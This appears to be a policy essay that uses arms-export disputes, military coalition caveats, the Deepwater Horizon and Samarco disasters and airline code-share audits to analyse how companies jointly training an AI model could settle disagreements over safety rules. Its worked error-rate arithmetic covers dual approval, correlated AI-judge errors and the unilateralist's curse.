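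In March 2018 Britain and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of intent for the sale of 48 Eurofighters. That October Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul, and Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia. New aircraft needed German parts, so Germany's decision prevented Britain from delivering them. Italian and Spanish companies also stood to lose their share of the work, although their governments hadn't made the decision.

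Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's foreign secretary, wrote to his German counterpart that he was "very concerned" about the effect on the British and European defence industry. GRIP also quotes the French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, who called joint weapons programmes with Germany meaningless if export bans applied to them. Germany later made exceptions that let work on joint programmes continue, but it still refused to approve new Eurofighters for Saudi Arabia. In July 2023 Chancellor Olaf Scholz said he expected no such approval soon.

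Six months later, in January 2024, the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said Germany would no longer block a British sale. She pointed out that Saudi Arabia had shot down missiles that the Houthi movement in Yemen had fired at Israel. Germany still held its export principles and its view of the killing, but it gave more weight to a new interest, Israel's security. A partner that relies on another's ethical objection, or plans around it, has to expect that the objection may depend on events unrelated to the product.

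The block kept new Eurofighters from Saudi Arabia for five years, but the country already had 72 and had used some in its war in Yemen. Britain kept supporting that fleet. The delay also gave a competitor an opening. Late in 2023, Saudi Arabia reportedly asked France's Dassault for a price on 54 Rafale fighters, which contain no part that Germany could withhold. Germany could reliably keep its own industry out of a sale, but it had much less power over which aircraft Saudi Arabia flew.

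### AI in the Franco-German-Spanish fighter programme

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) would have directly raised the question of rules for AI. France and Germany launched it in 2017, and Spain joined later. They planned a crewed fighter that would fly with drones, all connected by a secure data-sharing network called a "combat cloud". Software would find targets, suggest plans and control some of the drones, so the partners needed to know how much of an attack they could leave to the software.

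France, Germany and Spain had similar stated positions on autonomous weapons. In 2022 they and four other countries proposed at United Nations talks that states outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. The German coalition's 2021 programme had rejected lethal weapons wholly removed from human control. Also in 2021, the French defence ministry's ethics committee said France should renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons but could use partially autonomous ones under strict conditions.

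These positions rule out very little that an air force would want. Suppose a pilot authorises a drone to attack air-defence radars in a certain area during the next ten minutes, and the drone chooses which radar to hit. A human has set the target type, place and time, so all three governments could call the drone partially autonomous and allow it. They might still disagree about whether the pilot must see each radar first, or be able to cancel the attack if the radio link fails. The engineers are left to decide such questions unless the partners turn their common principle into requirements.

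The programme's ethics forum tried to do this. Airbus, which represented Germany in the project, and the Fraunhofer institute FKIE set up the forum in 2019 and brought in officials, officers, academics and church representatives. An Airbus-led white paper applied the European Union's checklist for trustworthy AI to planned functions such as target recognition and mission planning. Fraunhofer also worked on a demonstrator in which an operator uses AI to find air-defence vehicles and then decides whether to attack.

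Starting early was sensible, because changing an aircraft's controls is much cheaper before anyone has built them. But the forum was largely German and could only advise, so it couldn't have stopped a targeting function that a German expert found unacceptable. Neither the French government nor Dassault, the French lead company, had to follow its conclusions. Airbus would also have built much of the system that the forum was assessing.

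That was never tested, because in June 2026 President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed to abandon the joint fighter, a project of about €100 billion. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) attributes the failure to disputes over control and technical specifications, and to different military needs. Merz said that Germany, unlike France, didn't need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. *Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann, 2026) also emphasises the years of argument between Airbus and Dassault over who would lead and how to divide the work. Neither article mentions autonomous weapons, so there is no sign that AI ethics contributed.

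France is continuing alone. Its defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, told parliament that almost all of the €2.5 billion already invested would help it keep working on a fighter (Space War, *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*). The existing contracts run out at the end of 2026 (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*). Germany expects to choose a replacement by the end of March 2027. Its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, says it could either join the British-Italian-Japanese programme or have Airbus develop an aircraft with other European partners for the early 2040s (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Pistorius*).

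Some of the AI may outlast the joint aircraft project. Rinke reports that the combat cloud and other systems might continue under the FCAS name, and CSDS's *After FCAS* (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels research centre, argues that a shared digital network could be Europe's best remaining opportunity. Countries would then keep their own aircraft but exchange data through common software. If one country's AI identifies a target and another's aircraft attacks it, both sets of rules matter, and the first country may not know how the second used the identification.

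### What the British-Italian-Japanese treaty settles

Britain, Italy and Japan signed the founding treaty of their Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2023. The treaty created an organisation to manage the work, and it leaves exports subject to each country's laws. The treaty has no rule on autonomous weapons. Britain's 2022 policy opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but that policy doesn't bind Italy or Japan.

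Japan had to change its export rules to take part on equal terms, because they didn't allow it to sell a finished fighter to a country outside the programme. In March 2024 its cabinet agreed to permit such sales of the GCAP aircraft. The buyer had to have a defence equipment agreement with Japan and couldn't be a country where fighting was under way. The cabinet would also decide on each sale separately. Britain could still lose a customer if Japan refused a sale, but it knew the conditions more than a decade before the aircraft was due to enter service. Germany, by contrast, halted exports to Saudi Arabia after Britain had already announced its plans.

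German membership would add a fourth set of rules. *Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program* (Kington, 2026) reports that Italy denied opposing German entry and said it fully supported Germany. *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP* (Satam, 2026) describes fears that German industry would have a subordinate role. A latecomer would also have little influence over safety rules, since it would have to accept the existing ones or ask three governments to reopen them. Pistorius has said that Germany must first find out whether its entry would cause a delay that the others could hardly accept.

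### How coalitions fight under unequal rules

Armies that fight together rarely have the same rules, but they have found ways to cooperate without agreeing on them. One is the national caveat, a limit that a government places on how a coalition may use its forces. In Afghanistan, Germany kept most of its troops in the north and, until 2009, gave them narrower permission to use lethal force than some of their allies had. In 2008 *Der Spiegel* reported that German special forces had located a Taliban commander suspected of a major bombing, but let him go because they weren't under attack and had no authority to kill him. The caveat applied only to German forces, so American forces were still free to hunt him.

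Caveats create problems for the other countries. Those that fought in the more dangerous south complained that their soldiers took risks that others had declined. Some governments also didn't declare their limits, so commanders discovered them only when they asked for help. If commanders had known in advance, they could have planned to use other forces.

In air campaigns, a country can decide mission by mission whether to take part. Each nation that contributed to NATO's 2011 operation over Libya could place an officer, known as the red card holder, in the operations centre. If a proposed strike broke national rules, the officer withdrew that country's aircraft from it. The officer couldn't stop other countries from carrying out the strike, so the commander could either give the target to another country's aircraft or drop it.

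NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 came closer to giving each ally a right to stop joint action. A member government could block a target for the whole alliance, and France kept several bridges in Belgrade off the list. But the United States had the aircraft to act alone, and allies had less control over the missions it flew under its own command, which included some by its stealth bombers.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions puts the right to refuse into law. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and kill civilians years later. The convention, adopted in 2008, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer them, or to help anyone else do so. The United States never joined, although many of its NATO allies did. A strict reading of the ban on helping could have made it illegal for those allies to fight beside American forces.

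Under Article 21, members may take part in military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions, but they still can't use, acquire or transfer the weapons. They also can't "expressly request" the use of cluster munitions when the choice of munitions is exclusively their own. A Norwegian officer may therefore ask for American air support during an ambush, but can't ask for cluster bombs if the choice is the officer's alone. Members must also tell their partners about their obligations and do their best to discourage the use of the weapons.

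The article doesn't require a member to leave the coalition if discouragement fails. When the United States decided in 2023 to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his country discouraged their use, and Britain continued to arm Ukraine. Critics consider the article too permissive, but America's closest allies might have refused to sign a stricter treaty. Members still disagree about whether they may let an ally store or transport cluster munitions on their territory.

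### Which of these arrangements work for AI?

Two AI partners could copy any of these arrangements, but the effect depends on who holds the model:

| Arrangement among states | Can the partner go ahead anyway? | Closest equivalent for a shared AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Germany withholds an aircraft part | Only after replacing the part | The developer runs the model on its own servers and cuts off access |
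| A red card holder withdraws national aircraft | Yes, with other aircraft | One partner keeps the model out of its own products |
| Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions | Yes | One partner stays in the project but won't build, supply or request the forbidden use |
| An ally rejects a NATO target | Yes, outside NATO, if it has the means | A joint safety board rejects a release, but each partner has a copy of the weights |

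Germany had power over the Eurofighter because every new aircraft needed another German fuselage section, and aircraft already in service needed spare parts. A developer that keeps the weights and serves the model remotely has even more power, because it can cut off existing customers as well as new ones. Once it hands over the weights, it has almost no power, because the recipient can easily make more copies and a model doesn't wear out. The developer can refuse to supply the next version, but the old one keeps working. Anthropic was in this position with the version of Claude it had delivered to the American military.

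Copies of a model's weights are also hard to trace. Weapons exporters often make a buyer promise not to resell, and they have some chance of noticing if a fighter jet turns up in another air force. A model's weights fit on a few storage drives, and the original stays in place when someone copies them. A contract can forbid copying, but the partner that shared the weights may never learn of a breach.

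The right to refuse is easier to apply to AI, and it is enough to settle many disputes. If one company won't put a joint model into a product for children and the other will, the first can stay out, as a red card holder does in a military coalition. It should declare such limits before the work starts, so that its partner can find another supplier. Norway's decision not to use cluster munitions spares the civilians whom Norwegian forces would have bombed with them, whatever the United States does. But if a joint model can help a novice make a biological weapon, one partner's refusal to release it doesn't protect people if the other partner releases it.

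For a risk of that kind, the partners need to settle any right to stop the work before either receives a full copy of the model's weights. They could keep the model on servers that neither can operate without the other's authorisation, and hand over the weights only after both have accepted the test results. An export treaty can give its members two months to object because an aircraft takes years to build, but a partner with access to the servers could copy the weights in hours.

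## What do oil, mining and airline partnerships show?

Companies that share an oil well, a mine or a flight also have different safety rules. An oil company and the owner of the drilling rig it hires agree on whose rules apply to each task. Mining companies often let a jointly owned mine's managers run it, though a court may still hold the owners liable for an accident. A US airline that sells seats on a foreign partner's flights must first check that the partner meets a minimum safety standard.

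### One safety system for each task on an oil rig

The oil company in charge of an offshore well, called the operator, usually hires the rig and its crew from a drilling contractor. Each company has a safety management system, a set of rules for assessing hazards, approving changes and investigating accidents. A safety manager at the contractor Transocean testified that "we can't run both systems onboard one vessel". The companies therefore choose one system for daily use and list the exceptions in a *bridging document*. This is a lead-party rule, but the partners can agree to follow the other company's system on particular subjects.

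BP operated the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and Transocean owned the rig, the Deepwater Horizon. On 20 April 2010, gas from the well exploded, killing 11 workers and starting the worst offshore oil spill in US history. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) explains that the companies had chosen to drill under Transocean's system, with a bridging document to add BP's requirements.

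That document was five pages long. Its main table listed six subjects: fall protection, protective equipment, travel, general safe work practices, incident reporting and diving. All but incident reporting concerned injuries to individual workers, and incident reports could also have revealed dangers to the whole rig if someone had used them that way. The document had no measures to prevent a major accident such as a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas from a well. It provided for a joint steering team to meet every quarter and close gaps between the two systems, but set no date for forming the team.

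BP wrote the plan for sealing the well until another rig could arrive, and Transocean's crew did much of the work. Both companies made late changes to the plan without first assessing the hazards. The crew and BP's supervisors misread a pressure test whose results indicated that the well was leaking. A presidential commission found that neither company had a standard procedure for running or interpreting this test. A better bridging document could have named who had to approve late changes and defined which results counted as passing the test.

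Insurance Journal (2012) reported that the Board's preliminary findings listed the "minimal" document among several management failures underlying the blowout, though the investigators didn't claim that it caused the explosion. In its final report, the Board concluded that the document "failed to look ahead in a meaningful way toward major accident prevention". An earlier federal investigation had put most of the blame on BP, according to PBS's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Report Fingers BP's Safety Lapses* (2011). It also found that BP, Transocean and Halliburton, which had cemented the well, all broke federal regulations, according to Safety+Health's *Poor risk assessment contributed to BP spill*.

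I doubt better wording alone would have prevented the accident, because both companies already had stronger policies on major hazards and didn't apply them at Macondo. In May 2008 BP managers saw a proposal to list each safeguard against a blowout and name the company responsible for it, but the Board found little evidence that BP pursued the idea with its contractors. In September 2009 BP added requirements on major hazards to Transocean's contract, but they weren't due to apply until September 2010, five months after the explosion. In February 2010 a BP team reported that most of its bridging documents were outdated or poorly understood.

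The US government made safety management systems compulsory for offshore operators later in 2010. Under the current rules, published in the eCFR, an operator must evaluate a contractor's safety record and make sure the contractor has its own written safe work practices. The two must also agree in writing on the contractor's safety policies before work starts. A 2013 industry guide recommends contents for a bridging document, but companies don't have to follow it.

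Bridging documents had similar weaknesses in the North Sea, where regulators who audited 11 rigs in 2012 and 2013 found that the documents often left roles unclear and that the people they affected hadn't checked them properly. In April 2016 the Chemical Safety Board still saw a "culture of minimal regulatory compliance" in the Gulf of Mexico, according to ISHN's *CSB offshore risk management regulatory oversight still inadequate in Gulf* (2016).

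### The co-owners who didn't run the well

BP owned 65% of the Macondo lease. Anadarko, an American oil company, owned 25%, and MOEX, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Mitsui, owned 10%. They shared the costs and expected to share the profits, but BP ran the well. Non-operating owners usually approve budgets and receive data but have little say in daily decisions on the rig.

Anadarko and MOEX still had to pay for the accident. BP billed both for their shares of the clean-up. Anadarko refused at first, accusing BP of gross negligence, and then settled for $4 billion in 2011. MOEX paid about $1.1 billion. In 2015 a federal judge also fined Anadarko $159.5 million under the Clean Water Act because it was an owner of the well, although it had no role in operating it. The bridging document was between BP and Transocean, so a fuller one would have protected Anadarko and MOEX only if BP and Transocean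 had followed it.

AI partners could also divide their rules by task. One company's policy might govern tests for dangerous capabilities while the other's governs user monitoring. Dividing rules this way is harder in AI than on a rig, where a crew knows when it has stopped drilling and started diving. Work on one AI task can undo the safeguards for another. If one partner's fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, for example, the other's monitoring system has many more dangerous answers to catch. The bridging document would need a rule for changes that affect both tasks.

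Drillers also knew which disaster they had to prevent. Blowouts have happened since the oil industry began, so BP and Transocean had no good excuse for leaving them out. AI partners can list the risks they know about, but their list will probably be incomplete, so they need to decide in advance whose rules apply to a danger that neither policy mentions.

### Samarco: two owners and a separate management

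BHP and Vale, two of the world's largest mining companies, each owned half of Samarco, a Brazilian iron-ore producer. Samarco had its own managers and held the mining licence. It also owned and operated the Fundão dam, which stored tailings, the waste left after processing ore.

The dam collapsed on 5 November 2015, killing nineteen people. More than 40 million cubic metres of liquefied waste destroyed the village of Bento Rodrigues and flowed over 600 kilometres down the Doce River, reaching the Atlantic two weeks later (O'Farrell, 2025, High Court judgment in *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd*).

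The dam had had problems for years. Its original drains didn't follow the design, and after Samarco sealed them in 2009, their replacement left much of the waste saturated. As Samarco raised the dam, the extra weight squeezed out a soft layer underneath, "rather like squeezing toothpaste from a tube", in O'Farrell's words. The wet sand above then lost its support and began to flow.

In August 2014 part of the dam's slope failed. BHP's own engineering expert agreed at the trial that this was a warning and should have prompted a stability analysis. Such an analysis calculates a factor of safety, the ratio of the forces holding a slope in place to those pushing it down. At 1.0 the forces are equal and the slope is on the edge of failure. Samarco kept raising the dam without doing a proper analysis. O'Farrell found that such an analysis would have given parts of the dam a factor of safety below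 1.5, and that nobody would then have decided to keep raising it.

### Why the London court held BHP liable

More than 600,000 Brazilian people, businesses, towns and other bodies sued BHP in London, where it had a stock-exchange listing at the time of the collapse. The court applied Brazilian law. BHP argued that the dam was Samarco's responsibility, but O'Farrell ruled against it on 14 November 2025. Lord Justice Fraser (2026), in *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor*, sets out both sides' arguments and quotes her main findings:

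| BHP's argument | O'Farrell's finding |
|---|---|
| It didn't own or operate the dam | The law also covers anyone indirectly responsible, and in practice BHP and Vale controlled and operated Samarco |
| Any BHP people on Samarco's board and committees only exercised a shareholder's power | The committees let BHP and Vale influence the operation of the business as well as its strategy |
| It played a minor part in Samarco's projects | Its Brazilian iron-ore team was involved at every level, including detailed operations |
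| Nobody could have foreseen the collapse, and independent engineers had called the dam satisfactory | A stability review would have shown a serious risk of collapse by September 2014, if not earlier |

O'Farrell held BHP liable on two grounds. Brazil's environmental law makes a "polluter" pay whether or not it was at fault, and BHP counted as one because it was responsible for the activity that caused the collapse. She also found BHP at fault under the Civil Code. Browne Jacobson's *Municipio de Mariana v BHP Group UK*, a law firm's summary, explains that BHP allowed the waste to become saturated, failed to carry out studies or recommended repairs, and caused Samarco to keep raising the dam.

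The claimants also argued that BHP had abused its power as a controlling shareholder, but O'Farrell (2026) rejected this argument in *Município de Mariana v BHP*. This matters for other joint ventures because it suggests that BHP wasn't liable simply for holding half the shares. O'Farrell relied heavily on how BHP had used its position.

In January 2026 O'Farrell refused BHP permission to appeal against the liability findings, and in May the Court of Appeal refused too, which closed the ordinary route of appeal on liability. Clifford Chance's *Where foreign law is fact, is appeal a fiction?* (2026) discusses how English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, which made BHP's task harder because appeal judges rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. Fraser thought BHP's lawyers were picking out isolated documents from a five-month trial, which judges call "island-hopping".

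The claimants in this case are still waiting for compensation. The next trial, on the amount, is due to start in the second half of 2027 and run into 2028. Two law firms are fighting over who represents many of the claimants, and Law360's *Pogust-BGI Dispute Threatens £36B Dam Trial Prep, BHP Says* reports BHP's complaint that the dispute has disrupted trial preparations. *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos* (Parreiras, 2026) reports that in November the Court of Appeal agreed to consider who represents 442,000 of them.

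Vale isn't a defendant in the London case, but in July 2024 it agreed to pay half of any damages. Fosse 107's *High Court rules company liable for Brazil dam collapse* reports that Samarco and both owners also signed a settlement in Brazil that October, worth 132 billion reais (about £20 billion). BHP says the Brazilian settlements will cut the London claim by about half.

### What BHP changed, and what AI partners can learn

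After the collapse, BHP put a dedicated team in charge of its stakes in mines it doesn't operate and wrote an internal standard for overseeing them. The standard binds BHP's own staff. A jointly owned mine still has its own safety rules, and BHP generally needs the other owners' support to change them. The standard may help BHP notice a danger earlier, but it doesn't give BHP a right to stop work.

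The judgment could discourage owners from overseeing their ventures, because BHP's seats on Samarco's committees helped to prove that it controlled the company. A cautious lawyer might advise other owners to attend fewer meetings and ask fewer questions, which would make an accident more likely. This is probably also poor legal advice. O'Farrell faulted BHP for studies that nobody carried out, so an owner with real influence over a venture can't easily defend itself by not using it.

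The Samarco case suggests that if two AI companies jointly own a developer and help to run it, a court may hold them liable for its actions, even if it is a separate company with its own managers. Owners who sit on the committee that approves a model's release therefore need the same test results, and the same power to delay the release, as a legally responsible provider.

The case isn't a precedent for AI law. Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* describes it as Brazilian law applied to Brazilian facts, and neither the EU nor the United States has a comparable rule that makes an AI developer's owners pay without fault. The harm was also unusually easy to trace, since the mud came from Samarco's dam. If a criminal used several AI models to plan a cyberattack, the victims might never prove which one the attack depended on. A company that invests in a developer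 but has no part in its operations would also be less likely than BHP to be held liable.

### How airlines check a partner before selling its flights

In a code-share, one airline sells seats under its own flight code on an aircraft that another airline operates. A passenger might buy a ticket from Delta and fly with Korean Air. In 1999 Delta suspended its code-share with Korean Air after a series of crashes. In February 2000 the US government issued guidelines for checking foreign partners.

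A US airline has to audit its foreign partner before their code-share begins. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Code Sharing* explains that the audit must ensure that the partner's operations meet acceptable international standards, and that the US airline sends the results to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the country's aviation regulator. The FAA must also approve the arrangement under the code-share guidelines. The current version of those guidelines dates from December 2015, according to the FAA's *Foreign Operator Lists*.

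The standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. According to Morell in *Airline Perspective of IOSA*, the audit covers four sets of these standards, on crew licensing, aircraft operation, airworthiness and dangerous goods.

A US airline can also rely on an audit under IOSA, a programme run by the airlines' trade association, IATA. Several partners can use the same IOSA audit for two years instead of each inspecting the airline themselves. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that the FAA accepts these audits as equivalent to the US airline's own, reviews each one that supports a code-share, and also audits IATA.

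If the audit finds faults, the foreign airline has to correct them. Under the guidelines, the US airline shouldn't tell the FAA that its partner complies until the partner has finished. But in 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the FAA was letting airlines put off "nonsafety-critical" corrections without having defined which faults were critical. The FAA also lacked proper controls for checking that airlines had made the corrections. A later GAO update records that the government clarified the procedure in December 2006.

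The independent review matters because the US airline has a conflict of interest. It inspects a partner whose flights it wants to sell, so it may be tempted to treat a serious fault as minor. AI partners who agree to fix small problems after release would face the same temptation, and should define "small" before they see the results.

An airline can also lose a code-share through no fault of its own. The FAA separately assesses whether each country's regulator meets the international standards. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's did not, and Delta had to take its code off Aeromexico's flights until the FAA restored Mexico's rating in September 2023. Aeromexico could keep its existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones.

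### What a minimum standard leaves open

Airlines must both meet the international minimum standard to code-share, but a code-share audit doesn't require them to have the same rules. The airline operating the flight still decides how to fly it. If a US airline requires longer rest for its pilots than its foreign partner does, the partner can keep its own rule, and a passenger who buys a ticket from the US airline for a flight operated by the partner flies under the partner's rule.

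This suits airlines because each flight has one operator. When two companies train one AI model, both may be operating it, so they still need a rule for disagreements about safety measures beyond the minimum. They would also have to write the minimum standards themselves, because the AI industry's planned standards body hasn't yet opened. Governments agreed on the aviation standards over decades and revised them after accidents.

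An airline audit also stays relevant for much longer than an audit of an AI developer. After two years, an airline may have much the same aircraft, manuals and pilots, but an AI developer may have replaced its model several times. A partner could reasonably rely on a two-year-old audit of how the developer protects its model weights or reports incidents if those procedures hadn't changed, but it would need new test results for each model.

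## Which decision rule should settle a disagreement?

Companies that train an AI model together need a rule for settling disagreements about a test, a safeguard or a release. They can follow the stricter policy on each point, follow the lead company's policy on everything, let each company decide certain subjects, give the decision to a joint safety board, or appoint an outside decision-maker such as an arbitrator, a technical expert or a regulator.

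### Which conflicts can each rule resolve?

| Rule | Coverage gap | Difference in strictness | Contradiction | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rule | Yes, if the contract counts silence as the weaker policy | Yes | No | Each partner claims that its own policy is the stricter one |
| Lead-party rule | Only if the lead's policy covers the risk | Yes | Yes, but the other partner may break its own policy | Nobody can correct the lead's mistakes |
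| Division by task | Only if the partner in charge of the subject has a policy on it | Yes | Yes, but one partner may break its own policy | Work on one task weakens the safeguards for another |
| Joint safety board | Yes, if the members agree | Yes, if the members agree | Yes, if the members agree, but one partner may break its own policy | Deadlock, or a bargain over something other than safety |
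| Outside decision-maker | Yes | Yes | Yes, but one partner may break its own policy | A slow or poorly informed decision |

None of these rules removes a contradiction between policies. If a company has promised to publish its test results and the decision rule makes it follow a defence laboratory's secrecy rule, it knows what to do but breaks a public promise and possibly the law. Partners should look for contradictions before they sign, while they can still write an exception or drop the part of the project that causes the conflict.

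Following the stricter of the two requirements takes the least effort, because nobody has to meet or vote. This works well when the requirements differ only in amount, such as 15 days of testing versus 30, but fails when the partners fear different dangers, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did.

Division by task applies a lead-party rule to one subject at a time. It gives each decision to the partner that knows most about it, but the partners may leave out the most dangerous subject, as BP and Transocean did in their bridging document. The decision to release a model also depends on all the tasks together, so the partners still have to agree on who makes it.

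A joint board or an outside decision-maker can consider a risk that neither policy mentions, but an outside decision-maker can also reach a decision when the partners can't. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the release of the riskiest models. Until a regulator has that power, the partners have to appoint the decision-maker by contract, and the decision binds only them.

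### How often do two approvals go wrong?

If both partners have to approve a release, they let out fewer dangerous models but block more safe ones than if either could approve it alone. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses this trade-off for organisations in general. It compares hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if it passes every level of review, with polyarchies, where any one of several reviewers can approve it.

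Suppose each partner wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time and wrongly blocks a safe one 20% of the time. Suppose their errors are also independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If both partners must clear a model, they let a dangerous one through 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They let a safe one through 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and block it the other 36%.

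If either partner can approve a release alone, the partners release more dangerous models but block fewer safe ones. They stop a dangerous model only if both judge it correctly, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so they release the other 19%. They block a safe model only if both are wrong, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

Real partners' errors are rarely independent. Statisticians measure the link with a correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the partners always go wrong together. If each partner errs with probability $p$, the chance that both err is

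$$P(\text{both err}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both clear a dangerous model is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The chance that both wrongly block a safe model is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The chance that at least one of them blocks a safe model is 20% + 20% − 12%, or 28%, because adding the partners' separate rates double-counts the cases where both block it.

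| Who must approve | Correlation of errors | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner alone | – | 10% | 20% |
| Both partners | 0 | 1% | 36% |
| Either partner | 0 | 19% | 4% |
| Both partners | 0.5 | 5.5% | 28% |
| Either partner | 0.5 | 14.5% | 12% |

Whether to require a second approval depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 100 of 2,000 models are dangerous and the two organisations' errors are independent, a second approval prevents 9 dangerous releases and blocks 304 more safe models. It is worthwhile if a dangerous release does at least 34 times as much harm as blocking a safe model. Releasing a model that could help someone start an epidemic would easily do that much harm, but releasing one that might be rude to customers probably wouldn't.

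Correlation doesn't change this ratio. At a correlation of 0.5, the second approval prevents 4.5 dangerous releases and blocks 152 safe models, half as many of each as with no correlation. But the second review costs the same, so the partners get less for their money.

A committee can reduce both kinds of error. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require. Suppose a joint safety board has one member from each partner and one outsider, all with the same error rates as before, and needs two votes out of three. If their errors are independent, the board releases 2.8% of dangerous models and blocks 10.4% of safe ones. Both figures are much lower than for one partner alone. The gain shrinks if the outsider relies on the partners' tests.

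### Why shared tests raise the correlation

When two partners use the same test, any flaw in it can mislead both of them. Suppose the test misses the danger in about 5.3% of dangerous models, which both partners then clear, and each partner independently clears 5% of the remaining dangerous models by mistake. Each partner then wrongly clears about 10% of dangerous models, and about 5.5% are wrongly cleared by both, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between their errors.

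AI companies often use AI models to judge test answers, and these judges share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The errors of ten less accurate judges, built on models that anyone can download, had an average correlation of only 0.21.

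Agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families and calculated that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

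These experiments measured AI graders on language tasks, not safety teams deciding whether to release a model, so they don't establish what correlation to assume between two companies' teams. They do show that using graders from different companies isn't enough to make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found that pairs of leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as pairs from the same company. Pairing a leading model with a smaller, downloadable one gave a correlation of just 0.07, but the smaller models were much less accurate.

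Using the joint model to grade itself would be even worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an AI judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. The judge can therefore overrate weaker models, especially those from its own provider.

A second reviewer can also make the first less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. One fault might defeat all the guards at once, each guard might leave the work to the others, or managers might take more risks because they felt protected. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of these explanations, including the first.

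The same could happen to AI partners. If each checked less carefully because the other was also checking, and its rate of wrongly clearing dangerous models rose from 10% to 20%, then 12% of dangerous models would pass both checks, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the partners' errors. One careful partner working alone would wrongly clear only 10%.

Partners can make their errors less correlated without keeping secrets from each other. Each can design its own tests and record a rating before seeing the other's results. They can then exchange transcripts and look for mistakes. If they share everything from the start, they may agree sooner only because both have accepted the same error.

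### The unilateralist's curse

When several parties can each release a model, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. In the paper's model, it arises even though every party wants the common good and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If each of $N$ parties has an independent chance $p$ of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is $1 - (1-p)^N$. With $p$ at 10%, this gives the 19% in the table for two partners, and 41% for five. Partners face the curse whenever each has a full copy of the weights and nothing stops it from releasing the model alone.

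The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block a good project, because the most pessimistic party then decides. Two partners that each independently block 20% of safe models by mistake would together block 36%, and five would block 67%. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to free the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but he stays in the underworld because one giantess refuses.

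Their remedy, the principle of conformity, is that each party should become less willing to act or block alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this. First, the parties can share their evidence and reasoning. Second, each can discount its own judgement by asking what it would mean if everyone else disagreed. In one of their examples, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate of the benefit, but four parties should each act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Third, the parties can follow a group decision, such as a majority vote, even if they still think it wrong. Two partners who disagree can't settle the matter by majority vote, so they would need a third voter.

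The main objection is that people who defied the majority have often done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, adds the examples of Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so another principle of conformity would mainly slow progress.

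Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse could still be real if it has partly offset too much obedience in the past. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, takes a middle position. He thinks existing institutions often control the problem, since a drug company can pursue a doubtful molecule knowing that later trials will probably expose its dangers. He considers the curse most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and thinks future AI will combine all three.

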